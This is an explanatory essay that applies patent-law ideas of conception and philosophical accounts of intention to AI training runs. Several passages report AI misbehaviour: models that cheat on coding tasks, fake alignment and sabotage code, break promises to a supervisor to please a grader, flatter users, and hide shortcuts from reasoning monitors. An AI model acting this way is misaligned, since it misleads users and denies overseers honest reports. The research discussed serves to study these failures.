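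*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that emergent misalignment differs from disabling a model's safeguards, because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help. Later researchers produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. It appeared in three families of open models, and even a very small adjustment to a model could cause it.

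In principle, the broad misbehaviour must have been one of many behaviours that fitted the training data equally well, since a model could write insecure code and answer everything else normally. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for such alternatives, and found no strong examples of models that fitted the narrow data as well while staying better aligned in general. Counting every behaviour the objective permits can therefore exaggerate how much the model's behaviour could vary in practice. The data, the starting model and the optimizer may together make one outcome very likely, even if no developer expected it.

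MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar spread from reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed those cheats. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be better aligned than it was, and try to sabotage code, none of which the reward specified.

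The researchers then changed the task instructions to present cheating as acceptable, but kept the reward the same. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. This is probably because cheating against instructions is an example of misconduct in general, while cheating with permission is more like playing a game by unusual rules. Betley's security class fits this explanation, since the code was insecure in both versions of the data and only the reason for writing it changed.

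The result separates the objective from the behaviour unusually well. Two models had the same incentive to cheat, and both learned to, but they behaved very differently elsewhere because of a few words that had no effect on the score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the new instructions as a partial remedy that can still lead to unwanted behaviour in new situations.

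### Doing what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied an ambiguity that is harder to resolve. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. The model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, so no amount of such training data can distinguish them.

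To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning them on thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers one thing and somebody else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the two copies behave differently on the same task, the difference shows whose preference the model follows. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

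The researchers first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, except with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

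They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. On harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more often. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The trend towards the grader's preference was clear on two of the original four coding tests and mixed on the other two.

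In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

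The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it had learned the opposite. So a developer who tested the late checkpoint under a grader known to reward honesty could easily have concluded that training had made it more honest.

Training that rewarded cheating strengthened the effect. On one question of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. The effect was much smaller in another open model, Kimi K2.5, where the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

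Reinforcement learning may not always produce the effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a write-up of a course project, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs in many ways from the model in the original experiment, and a single failed replication can't show which difference matters, but it is evidence against the idea that this kind of training automatically produces grader-pleasing.

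In CoinRun, researchers could break the tie by moving the coin. To break the tie between a model that does what the developer intended and one that does what the grader rewards, the developer has to find cases where the two differ. The obvious response to a known case is to correct the grader, which restores the tie. In cases the developer doesn't know about, training favours the model that does what the grader rewards.

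Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes pleasing the grader as one of a family of motivations, other than doing what developers intend, that would do equally well in training. A model might, for instance, care about reward for its own sake, or want approval only to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues also draw this distinction, but their test can't detect it. Redwood Research adds that models with such motivations are far from certain to arise.

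### What can developers predict before training?

Developers can predict a model's score better than they can predict its character. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight language models and seven training algorithms. A very simple part of the change in a model's weights accounted for over 99 percent of its improvement in reasoning, and that part changed at a nearly constant rate, so researchers could predict the final result from an early stretch of training. But this method requires starting the training run, and it predicts how well the model will meet the objective, which is the part of its behaviour that the objective already specifies.

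The Price equation tracked the sycophancy experiment closely, with an average error below 0.016 in every condition. But it has a similar limit. Nobody can calculate ω until a training step is over, because it compares the model's probabilities before and after the step. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes rather than to forecast them.

Their other experiments do suggest what information a forecast could use. They tracked 15 internal features of a model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. Features that went with high reward at the start generally grew stronger, and those that went with low reward generally weakened, though most of this happened in the first few steps. In a simulation, they also found that a trait cannot spread if none of the possible outputs has it. A developer who wants to know which traits will grow could therefore start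 by looking at what the model already does before reinforcement learning, and which of those behaviours tend to accompany high reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies the same starting point and describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in the training that follows.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar for emergent misalignment. They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a question would be after narrow fine-tuning by using its internal response to that question beforehand. If this holds more widely, a developer could learn which questions are likely to get misaligned answers without fine-tuning the model.

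*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fits a mathematical model to some training runs and uses it to predict others, including whether reinforcement learning will teach a language model a particular kind of misconduct, bluffing. The outcome depends on a ratio that describes the training set-up. Near the tipping point, two versions of the mathematical model give different forecasts. When the ratio is 0.93, one version puts the chance of a particular outcome after 100 steps between 46 and 69 percent, depending on the runs used to fit it, and the other puts it between 11 and 16 percent. At 0.95, after 160 steps, both put it at 98 percent or more. Away from the tipping point, a developer could have a fairly good idea of what would happen.

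The most ambitious attempt at a general theory is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes in numbers which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. People have mostly argued about those pressures in words, and the researchers want measurements to test those arguments. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

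Training across varied environments can favour reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader scores highly, because this habit can earn reward in all of them. A trick that works in only one environment earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, enough variety in training can make it dominant, and the rarer it is, the more variety this takes.

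Adding variety fixed CoinRun. If the prediction is right, more variety would rule out narrow mistakes such as running to the wall, but it would also encourage a general strategy that developers may like even less.

It is also a prediction about tendencies rather than particular acts. Someone could know that a model will probably become more interested in its grader without knowing that it will promise a supervisor not to use a tool and then use it. Theorists still have much to work out even about tendencies. The UK AI Security Institute writes that developers control only "a few dials", such as the choice of optimizer and the order of the data, and still lack a concise theory that predicts where a given setting will lead. Tests of existing models don't fill this gap, since they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026).

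### Prediction and ordinary skill

Suppose we apply the ordinary-skill test from the CRISPR dispute to a developer who wants a model that checks every sum and ignores wrong hints. When hints in the sycophancy experiment were right 75 percent of the time, one run in three produced a model that resisted wrong hints. The developer might therefore have to train the model several times and test each result. That is tolerable for a small model learning arithmetic, but for a large one it would amount to extensive experimentation, and the developer might not know what to test for.

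With a reliable theory of training, a developer could calculate which traits a given objective, dataset and starting model would produce, and adjust the plan until the forecast matched the aim. Carrying out the plan would then take only ordinary skill and little searching, so under the objective element of the patent test, the developer's idea of the model's behaviour would be complete before training began.

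Better forecasts would also make developers aware of more side effects. If a developer reads that a planned objective will produce a model that follows wrong hints, and runs the training anyway, they have that behaviour in mind beforehand. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an output shows an undesirable trait, which also requires someone to have thought of the trait and found a way to measure it.

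But by analogy with the T-cell ruling in the AZT case, a developer who could have forecast a behaviour and never did would not have conceived it. Even if advances in the science of training made the field more predictable for everybody, the subjective element of the test would still depend on what each developer had looked at.

How specific the forecast is would also matter. "The model will become more sycophantic" describes a class of behaviours, as "a compound that binds to this protein" describes a class of compounds. A forecast that the model will choose a wrong answer to a sum because the user suggested it is much closer to a definite idea. The experiments on hints and bluffing suggest that forecasts this specific may be feasible when researchers already know which behaviour to measure. The experiments are less helpful in cases like the hostile answers that followed training on insecure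 code, where the hard part was thinking to ask whether such answers would occur.

Developers don't need a theory to form an idea of a behaviour, because they can train a small model first and watch what it does. This is closer to trial and error than to calculation, but it can work just as well. If a small model starts following wrong hints, its developer has a definite idea of that behaviour before the large run begins, even if nobody yet knows whether the large model will do the same.

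## Which results of real training runs had their developers conceived?

Researchers who move a coin or plant a misleading hint have chosen in advance which behaviour to watch. A company that trains a model for general use has a broader aim, and the model can behave in ways that nobody thought to test. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google have each described a training run whose result surprised them. DeepSeek was pleased with the result, OpenAI withdrew its model, and Google found that a penalty had affected a part of the model's output that it wasn't meant to affect.

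To judge what the developers had conceived, it helps to know what objective they set, what they could have described before the run, what the run produced, when somebody recognised it, and what the developers did next. The companies wrote these accounts afterwards, so the evidence is weaker than a patent court would like. DeepSeek has some reason to make its result sound surprising, and OpenAI has some reason to make its own sound hard to foresee. How a company set up a run is better evidence, because later events can't change it.

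### A model that learned to write "wait"

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek published R1-Zero in January 2025. Developers had relied heavily on solutions written out by people to teach language models to reason. DeepSeek left these out and trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, directly with reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*, that they chose this approach deliberately. They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model tried, and that unrestricted training would do more to encourage new patterns.

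The objective had two parts with equal weight. The first rewarded correct answers, which a program could check against a known solution or a set of tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* describes this part as a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between two markers, apart from the answer. The prompt also told the model to reason first and then answer. The objective did not measure whether the reasoning was good or whether it stayed in one language.

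For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training algorithm compared each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward for this response − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format but only four have the right answer. Each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The optimizer then makes responses like the four more likely and responses like the other twelve less likely. It doesn't separate the parts of a response that made it correct from the rest. If responses that recheck a step are correct more often, rechecking becomes more common, even though nobody rewarded rechecking itself.

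The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised it to 86.7 percent. Both of the higher scores are well above the average for human competitors. The model also reasoned at greater length, using hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Partway through an algebra problem, an intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment", and started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues write that this was an aha moment for them too.

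The developers had certainly conceived of a model that reasons before it answers, because their prompt told it to. They had probably conceived of long reasoning as well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper on the same model, reports a limit of 32,768 tokens per response from the start of training, far more than a short explanation needs. OpenAI had also released o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024.

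Self-checking is a harder case. The researchers could easily have described it, since careful people check their work, but under the T-cell ruling it matters whether they actually had it in mind. Their stated hypothesis was only that new kinds of reasoning would emerge. A team that holds back its own ideas about how to reason, so that training can produce others, has what the patent courts call a research plan, and what the training produces was not part of the team's idea. So the researchers had probably not conceived the self-checking before the run, though notes from the time could show otherwise.

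A common objection to DeepSeek's account is that the base model already showed self-checking. Guo and colleagues concede part of this when they conclude that models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks" before any reinforcement learning. The objection also fits the simulation by Soubki and colleagues, in which a trait could not spread if no possible output had it. It counts against the idea that reinforcement learning created self-checking from nothing, but it doesn't settle whether the developers had conceived it. They would have had a definite idea of what training might strengthen if they had watched the base model recheck a sum. If they had never looked, they were in the same position as Peter Cooper, whose tubes had fibrils of the right length before he knew that length mattered.

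DeepSeek's researchers also did more during the run than their description suggests. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in reasoning to the model's own adaptation and not to "external modifications". But at step 8,200 of 10,400, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, both response length and the score jumped as a result. By then the developers had presumably noticed that long reasoning helped, so the even longer reasoning in the last fifth of the run can't have surprised them much.

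The researchers had not planned for R1-Zero to mix languages. It sometimes combined English and Chinese in a single piece of reasoning, and people found its reasoning hard to read. The researchers attribute the mixing to the base model, which had learned mainly from those two languages. That makes sense in hindsight, but nothing in the set-up suggests that anybody had thought of it. If they had, they could have added a reward for using one language, as they did in the next model.

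When the researchers trained the next model, DeepSeek-R1, they already had a definite idea of long reasoning with self-checks, because they had seen it in R1-Zero. They also knew about the language problem. They first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. They then added a language reward to the objective, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. In their tests this reward slightly lowered performance, but they accepted that because people prefer readable reasoning. R1 may still reason in English when asked a question in a third language, which Guo and colleagues list among its limitations.

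The patent rule of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice would help DeepSeek if it wanted credit for the self-checking. Its researchers could argue that they completed the idea when they recognised what the model was doing, much as the professor in the USPTO's cancer-drug example completed hers when she tested her compound.

### An update that flattered people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to improve the model's default personality and make it feel more intuitive and effective, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become far too agreeable.

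OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, describes the training in more detail. The company rates a model's responses using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

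Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the candid reply 5 and the flattering one 9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, then

candid reply = 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering reply = 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The candid reply scores higher overall when w is below one third. Above that, the flattering reply does, even though neither signal's score for either reply has changed. A developer who tested the new signal at a weight of 0.2 would find no problem, and might not expect one when other changes to the training raised its effective weight to 0.4.

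Besides praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI writes that it did not intend this.

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. An engineer with ordinary skill could also have trained a model to flatter people. So OpenAI had conceived sycophancy as a kind of behaviour, even though it wanted to prevent it.

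It is less clear whether anybody at OpenAI had pictured the forms the behaviour took. The company had research projects on mirroring (copying a user's manner) and emotional reliance, so some of its staff had thought about related problems. But it says advice on deeply personal matters was not a primary focus at the time. Under *Oka v. Youssefyeh*, having the class of behaviour in mind may not be enough for conception, and encouraging an angry person to act rashly differs from telling somebody their poem is wonderful.

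There is also no sign that anyone connected sycophancy with this update before the training. OpenAI expected the change to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. It probably would have done so if it had expected the reaction that followed. The facts are much like those of the T-cell patent. OpenAI's staff had enough information to infer the result, since they knew about the risk of sycophancy and knew they were rewarding what users liked. The Federal Circuit would consider that knowledge, but would not treat it as proof that anyone had made the inference.

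Under patent law, particular people must have conceived the invention. OpenAI writes "we" for the people who had discussed sycophancy, the people who added the new signal, and the people who decided to release the model. Collaborators can combine their contributions, but if the researchers who worried about sycophancy never spoke to the ones who added the signal, perhaps nobody at OpenAI had the whole idea.

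### What the testers noticed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. None of the tests it required for a release measured sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

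The testers seem not to have recognised the result, in the sense of noticing the property that mattered. One could argue that they had, because excessive agreeableness is partly a matter of tone. But somebody who finds a model's manner slightly off may be thinking of its vocabulary or its jokes, and could not yet say that it encourages people in their anger. *Estee Lauder v. L'Oreal* seems the closer match, because the tests in that case had succeeded before anyone realised it. The testers' remarks were a good reason to look further, and OpenAI agrees that it should have paid closer attention.

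By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had recognised that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the measurements look good. If it had released the same update again in May, it could no longer have said it had not pictured the result.

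### A penalty in the wrong place

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google's post of October 13, Dragan and Popa (2026) give an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In one training run, Google meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts, a form of specification gaming, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could therefore lose points for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one.

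The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any product. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. Somebody who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

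Suppose the 26 percent rise in features that usually accompany shortcuts reflects an equal rise in the number of shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would then be 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned would fall only from about 89 to about 80. Most of the 61 percent drop in wording would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut it mentioned, and very little from its mentioning fewer shortcuts. This calculation is rough because the features are not a direct count of shortcuts.

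Google compared the run with a similar one in which the reasoning could not affect the penalty, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the silence, though one pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Earlier research had reported that penalising a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide misconduct rather than stop it.

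Google's researchers probably knew about this effect in general, since the company's practice is to avoid such penalties. But they can't have had in mind that this run would produce it, because they didn't know when they started training that the penalty would reach the reasoning. DeepSeek and OpenAI had at least chosen the objectives that produced their unexpected results, whereas nobody had chosen the part of Google's objective that caused the harm.

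This makes the run a closer match than OpenAI's boat to the case of Hiram Berdan's gun, in which a curved hinge made up for his workmen's mistake. Google's staff put a penalty in the wrong place, and the optimizer found behaviour that fitted the mistake. The objective Google intended had no penalty on reasoning, just as Berdan's design had no curve. The comparison supports Google only on the question of what it had conceived, because Google's own staff made this mistake, whereas Berdan was not in the workshop when his men made theirs.

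The researchers recognised the silent shortcuts when they went back to analyse the existing run. The outputs had contained the evidence all along, but under the rule against backdating recognition, Google did not know about the shortcuts until somebody measured them. Cheng gives another example. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows, but outsiders found this out only later because the benchmark that measures it did not exist when Google released the model.

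### The three runs compared

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GPT-4o update | Google's small run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Correct answers in a set format | Several reward signals, including a new one from users' ratings | Solving tasks, with a penalty for shortcuts that also reached the reasoning |
| What the developers could describe beforehand | A model that reasons before answering and solves more problems | A more intuitive personality, and sycophancy as a known risk | A model that takes fewer shortcuts |
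| What appeared | Longer reasoning, self-checking and mixed languages | Flattery, and encouragement of anger and impulsive acts | Less mention of shortcuts, with more signs of them in the solutions |
| When somebody recognised it | At least partly during training | Testers had vague doubts before release, and OpenAI identified the problem two days after completing it | When Google analysed the run afterwards |
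| What the developers did next | Kept the reasoning and rewarded the next model for using one language | Restored the old version and added tests for sycophancy | Used the run to explain why it doesn't penalise reasoning |
| Had they conceived it? | Reasoning before answering, yes; self-checking, probably not; mixed languages, no | Sycophancy as a kind of behaviour, yes; the forms it took, unclear | Hidden shortcuts as a general effect, probably; as a result of this run, no |

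### How finely should we describe a result?

Most of these verdicts would change if the result were described differently. DeepSeek had in mind a model that gets more answers right, but not one that suddenly starts writing "wait", and R1-Zero fits both descriptions. Developers have conceived everything their models do if the description is vague enough, and nothing if it is detailed enough, because nobody pictures a model's exact words in advance.

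Patent law avoids most of this problem because the claims define the invention. Applicants also have a reason not to claim too much: a broader claim covers more products, but it is easier to invalidate because it includes more of what people had already made. Nobody writes a claim for the result of a training run, so people arguing about it can choose whichever description suits them. A person whom GPT-4o had encouraged to do something rash would call the result sycophancy, which OpenAI had discussed. OpenAI could call it sycophancy caused by a combination of changes that each looked beneficial, which apparently nobody had thought of.

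One way to choose is to include only the features that made the result important. DeepSeek's researchers cared about the self-checking, and the word "wait" was mainly a convenient sign of it. The important feature of Google's run was that the model took shortcuts silently, whichever words it left out. But people may disagree about what was important, and a company may change its mind. OpenAI's first post described responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its second, later the same week, added the anger, the impulsive actions and the risks to mental health. Someone who had pictured the first description before the release might not have pictured the second.

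It seems better to ask whether an ordinary engineer could use the description to write a test for the behaviour, without referring to the training score. This is close to the ordinary-skill requirement in patent law, and it excludes the vaguest descriptions. "New reasoning capabilities" would fail, because an engineer wouldn't know what to look for. "Rechecks an earlier step before giving the answer" would pass, as would "takes a shortcut without mentioning it", which Google measured. Sycophancy also passes, since OpenAI wrote tests for it once it decided to.

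The drawback of this rule is that any fault on a developer's list of known risks would count as conceived, even if nobody had connected it with the run that produced it. Patent courts have had little reason to consider this, because inventors don't usually apply for patents on things they were trying to avoid. By the reasoning of the AZT decision, OpenAI could have had the idea of an update that flattered people without expecting its own update to do so. Whether a developer expected a result from a particular run has to be a separate question.

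Even a description that an engineer can test may leave open how much of the behaviour counts. The updated GPT-4o was "noticeably more sycophantic", which suggests that the earlier version was already somewhat sycophantic. Google's model was already taking some shortcuts silently when the run began. A patent can specify the degree with a range, such as fibrils of 5 to 100 microns, and a court can then ask whether the inventor had that range in mind. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy in its release tests, so nobody there could have said how much they had in mind. Google's researchers could in principle have measured the 11.2 percent at the start of their run. They would then have had a definite idea of silent shortcuts, but still no idea that the share would more than triple.

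## Is conceiving a result the same as intending it?

Before OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, some of its staff had sycophancy in mind as a fault to avoid. So a person can conceive of a behaviour and hope it never occurs.

Conceiving a result and intending it are still arguably closely related. Nobody can intend a result without some idea of what it is, and a person can conceive or intend a result while doubting that it will happen. The AZT inventors had conceived their treatment before they had good evidence that it would work. Bratman (1984) writes in *Two Faces of Intention* that he may intend to stop at the bookstore on the way home while knowing that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" on his bike and may well ride past. Other philosophers, including Paul Grice, hold that people intend only what they believe they will do, so the parallel is disputed.

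The main difference is that intending involves commitment. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if he knows he can't do both. But it would be irrational to intend both, because people use intentions to plan, and a plan that can't work is useless. Conceiving has no such limit. An engineer can have complete ideas for two engines that would fit the same space and intend to build neither.

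Intending usually takes less detail than conceiving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that on Bratman's theory, plans are typically partial and people fill them in as they go. Someone can intend to spend August in Italy before choosing a single town. An inventor with an idea that sketchy would not yet have conceived the invention. A developer can likewise intend to make a model better at mathematics without having conceived how it will reason.

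What developers pictured and what they wanted can therefore come apart in both directions. Results from DeepSeek and OpenAI illustrate the four combinations.

| | Wanted | Not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Pictured beforehand | DeepSeek-R1 reasons in one language, which its developers rewarded | The same reward slightly lowers R1's performance, which the developers accepted |
| Not pictured beforehand | R1-Zero checks its own work (probably not pictured) | OpenAI's boat circles the lagoon |

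DeepSeek clearly intended the model to reason in one language. The lost performance is harder to classify. The developers knew about it and went ahead, but it was a drawback to them, not a reason for adding the reward. The self-checking is also hard to classify. The researchers wanted new ways of reasoning before the run, but they could welcome self-checking in particular only after seeing it.

### One act under several descriptions

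In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* quotes her example of a man sawing a plank that belongs to Smith. The man may be aware that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank, even though both descriptions refer to the same action.

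Anscombe would find out which descriptions count by asking the man "Why are you doing that?", meaning what his reasons are. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, imagines typing a handout on a computer that will crash after a few more keystrokes. He can say that he is typing to prepare for class, but if asked why he is making the computer crash, he can only say that he didn't know he was. So he is typing intentionally but not crashing the computer intentionally.

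OpenAI's researchers also did one thing that can be described in several ways. They trained an agent on the game's score, and in doing so produced a boat that circled a lagoon. They could have given reasons for using the score, but if somebody had asked them during the run why they were producing a boat that circled, they would have said they didn't know they were.

Speaks discusses an objection to making so much depend on what people know. A professor tells a student, "That is the stupidest comment I have ever heard", without realising the remark is rude. Many people would say the professor was intentionally rude. A developer who rewards whatever users approve of, and never notices that users approve of flattery, seems in a similar position. Speaks replies that we may want to hold the professor responsible for something he should have known, which doesn't require us to call the rudeness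 intentional. This is a good reply because it allows us to criticise the developer without inventing a state of mind for them.

### Wanting whatever scores highest

In OpenAI's game, circling scored higher than completing the course normally. If the person who set the goal admits to having wanted whatever scored highest, did that person intend the circling?

Bratman describes a shooter who knows that the single target ahead is either target 1 or target 2 but can't see the label, which is on the back. Hitting either earns a reward, so the shooter fires and hits what turns out to be target 1. Bratman thinks it plausible that the shooter intentionally hit one of the two targets but did not intentionally hit target 1. By the same reasoning, a goal-setter who wants whatever scores highest intentionally produces a high scorer. It doesn't follow that they intentionally produce a boat that circles,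 even if the high scorer is such a boat.

Some goal-setters may be more indifferent than the shooter. A landlord who tells an agent to get the tenants out and adds "I don't care how" seems to accept whatever the agent does. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil calls such intentions "stoic". A person with a stoic intention wants a certain result and accepts any event that helps to bring it about. Keil doubts that such intentions exist. He argues that nobody can include an unforeseeable event in a plan, and that pretending otherwise would "blur the distinction between things we do and things that happen to us".

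But the landlord may have thought of arson and decided that it would be acceptable if nothing else worked. Courts have sometimes treated this kind of conditional intention as sufficient for a crime. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites the case of a US carjacker who argued that he had no intent to kill because he would have killed the people in the car only if they had refused to hand over the keys. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, though courts have decided other cases differently. A developer who pictures a model cheating on its tests and thinks "if that scores highest, so be it" has a similar attitude towards the cheating. Saying "I don't care how" is much worse when the speaker has particular methods in mind.

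OpenAI's researchers wanted a boat that raced well and expected the score to pick one out, so they weren't indifferent in either way. Someone who uses a description as a proxy for what they want doesn't intend everything that fits it. For example, a manager who wants someone honest and hard-working might ask for the employee with the most sales. If the top seller turns out to be a fraud, the manager hasn't got the kind of person they wanted, even though the fraud fits the description.

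People can, however, intend a result they have not pictured in full. Keil quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that however detailed an intention is, it can be carried out in endless ways that the person does not want. Keil compares plans to novels, which also leave details unspecified. Flaubert never tells us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so that question has no answer. When a plan is carried out, though, every detail it left open turns out one way or another.

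This helps to distinguish R1-Zero's self-checking from the boat's circling. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately left open how the model would reason, intending it to find some effective way, and self-checking was part of the way it found. OpenAI's researchers left open what route the boat would take, but not whether it would finish. The self-checking is therefore closer to something the developers intended, although neither group had pictured what it got.

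### Two targets, of which only one can fall

Bratman argues that people can also do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In his example, a video game player guides a missile towards a target. The game is difficult and he doubts he will succeed, but he is skilled, and he hits the target in the way he was trying to. It seems clear that he hits it intentionally.

Now he plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He knows the machines are linked and will shut down if he is about to hit both targets at the same time, so he can hit either target but not both. Hitting either one earns a reward. He reasonably decides to try for both, because that improves his chances of hitting one, and he hits target 1.

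Bratman thinks the player again hits target 1 intentionally. If doing something intentionally always required intending to do it, the player must have intended to hit target 1, and also target 2, since he was trying just as hard to hit it. He would then have intended two things he knew he couldn't do together, which would be irrational. But the way he played wasn't irrational, so Bratman concludes that he aimed at each target without intending to hit either one in particular.

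The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hugh McCann's objection that this needlessly treats aiming and intending as separate states of mind. He would say instead that the player intended both hits and that it is sometimes reasonable to have inconsistent intentions. McCann's version is simpler, but it gives up some of what distinguishes an intention from a wish. On either view, the player hits target 1 intentionally.

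A company could be in the same position. Suppose it starts training two models, a brief assistant and a thorough one, but can afford to finish only one. As soon as either model passes its tests, the company will stop training the other. The brief assistant passes first. The company has produced it intentionally, although nobody had settled on producing that model. Showing that a result was not in the plan therefore isn't enough to prove that it was an accident.

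But the player had both targets in view and used each separately to guide the hand aiming at it. Bratman contrasts him with someone who has one gun and can only fire in the general direction of two targets close together. If that person hits target 1, they have intentionally hit one of the targets, but not target 1 in particular. A developer who chooses a score and waits is more like the person with one gun, except that there may be thousands of targets and the developer may not be able to see them. A developer who checks the model between rounds, notices a behaviour and adjusts the training to get more of it is more like the player aiming with both hands.

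### Getting what you wanted by a fluke

A result can match a person's aim exactly without being intentional. Keil describes Roderick Chisholm's case of a reckless driver who runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle he wanted to kill. In another case, a gunman's shot misses the victim but startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death.

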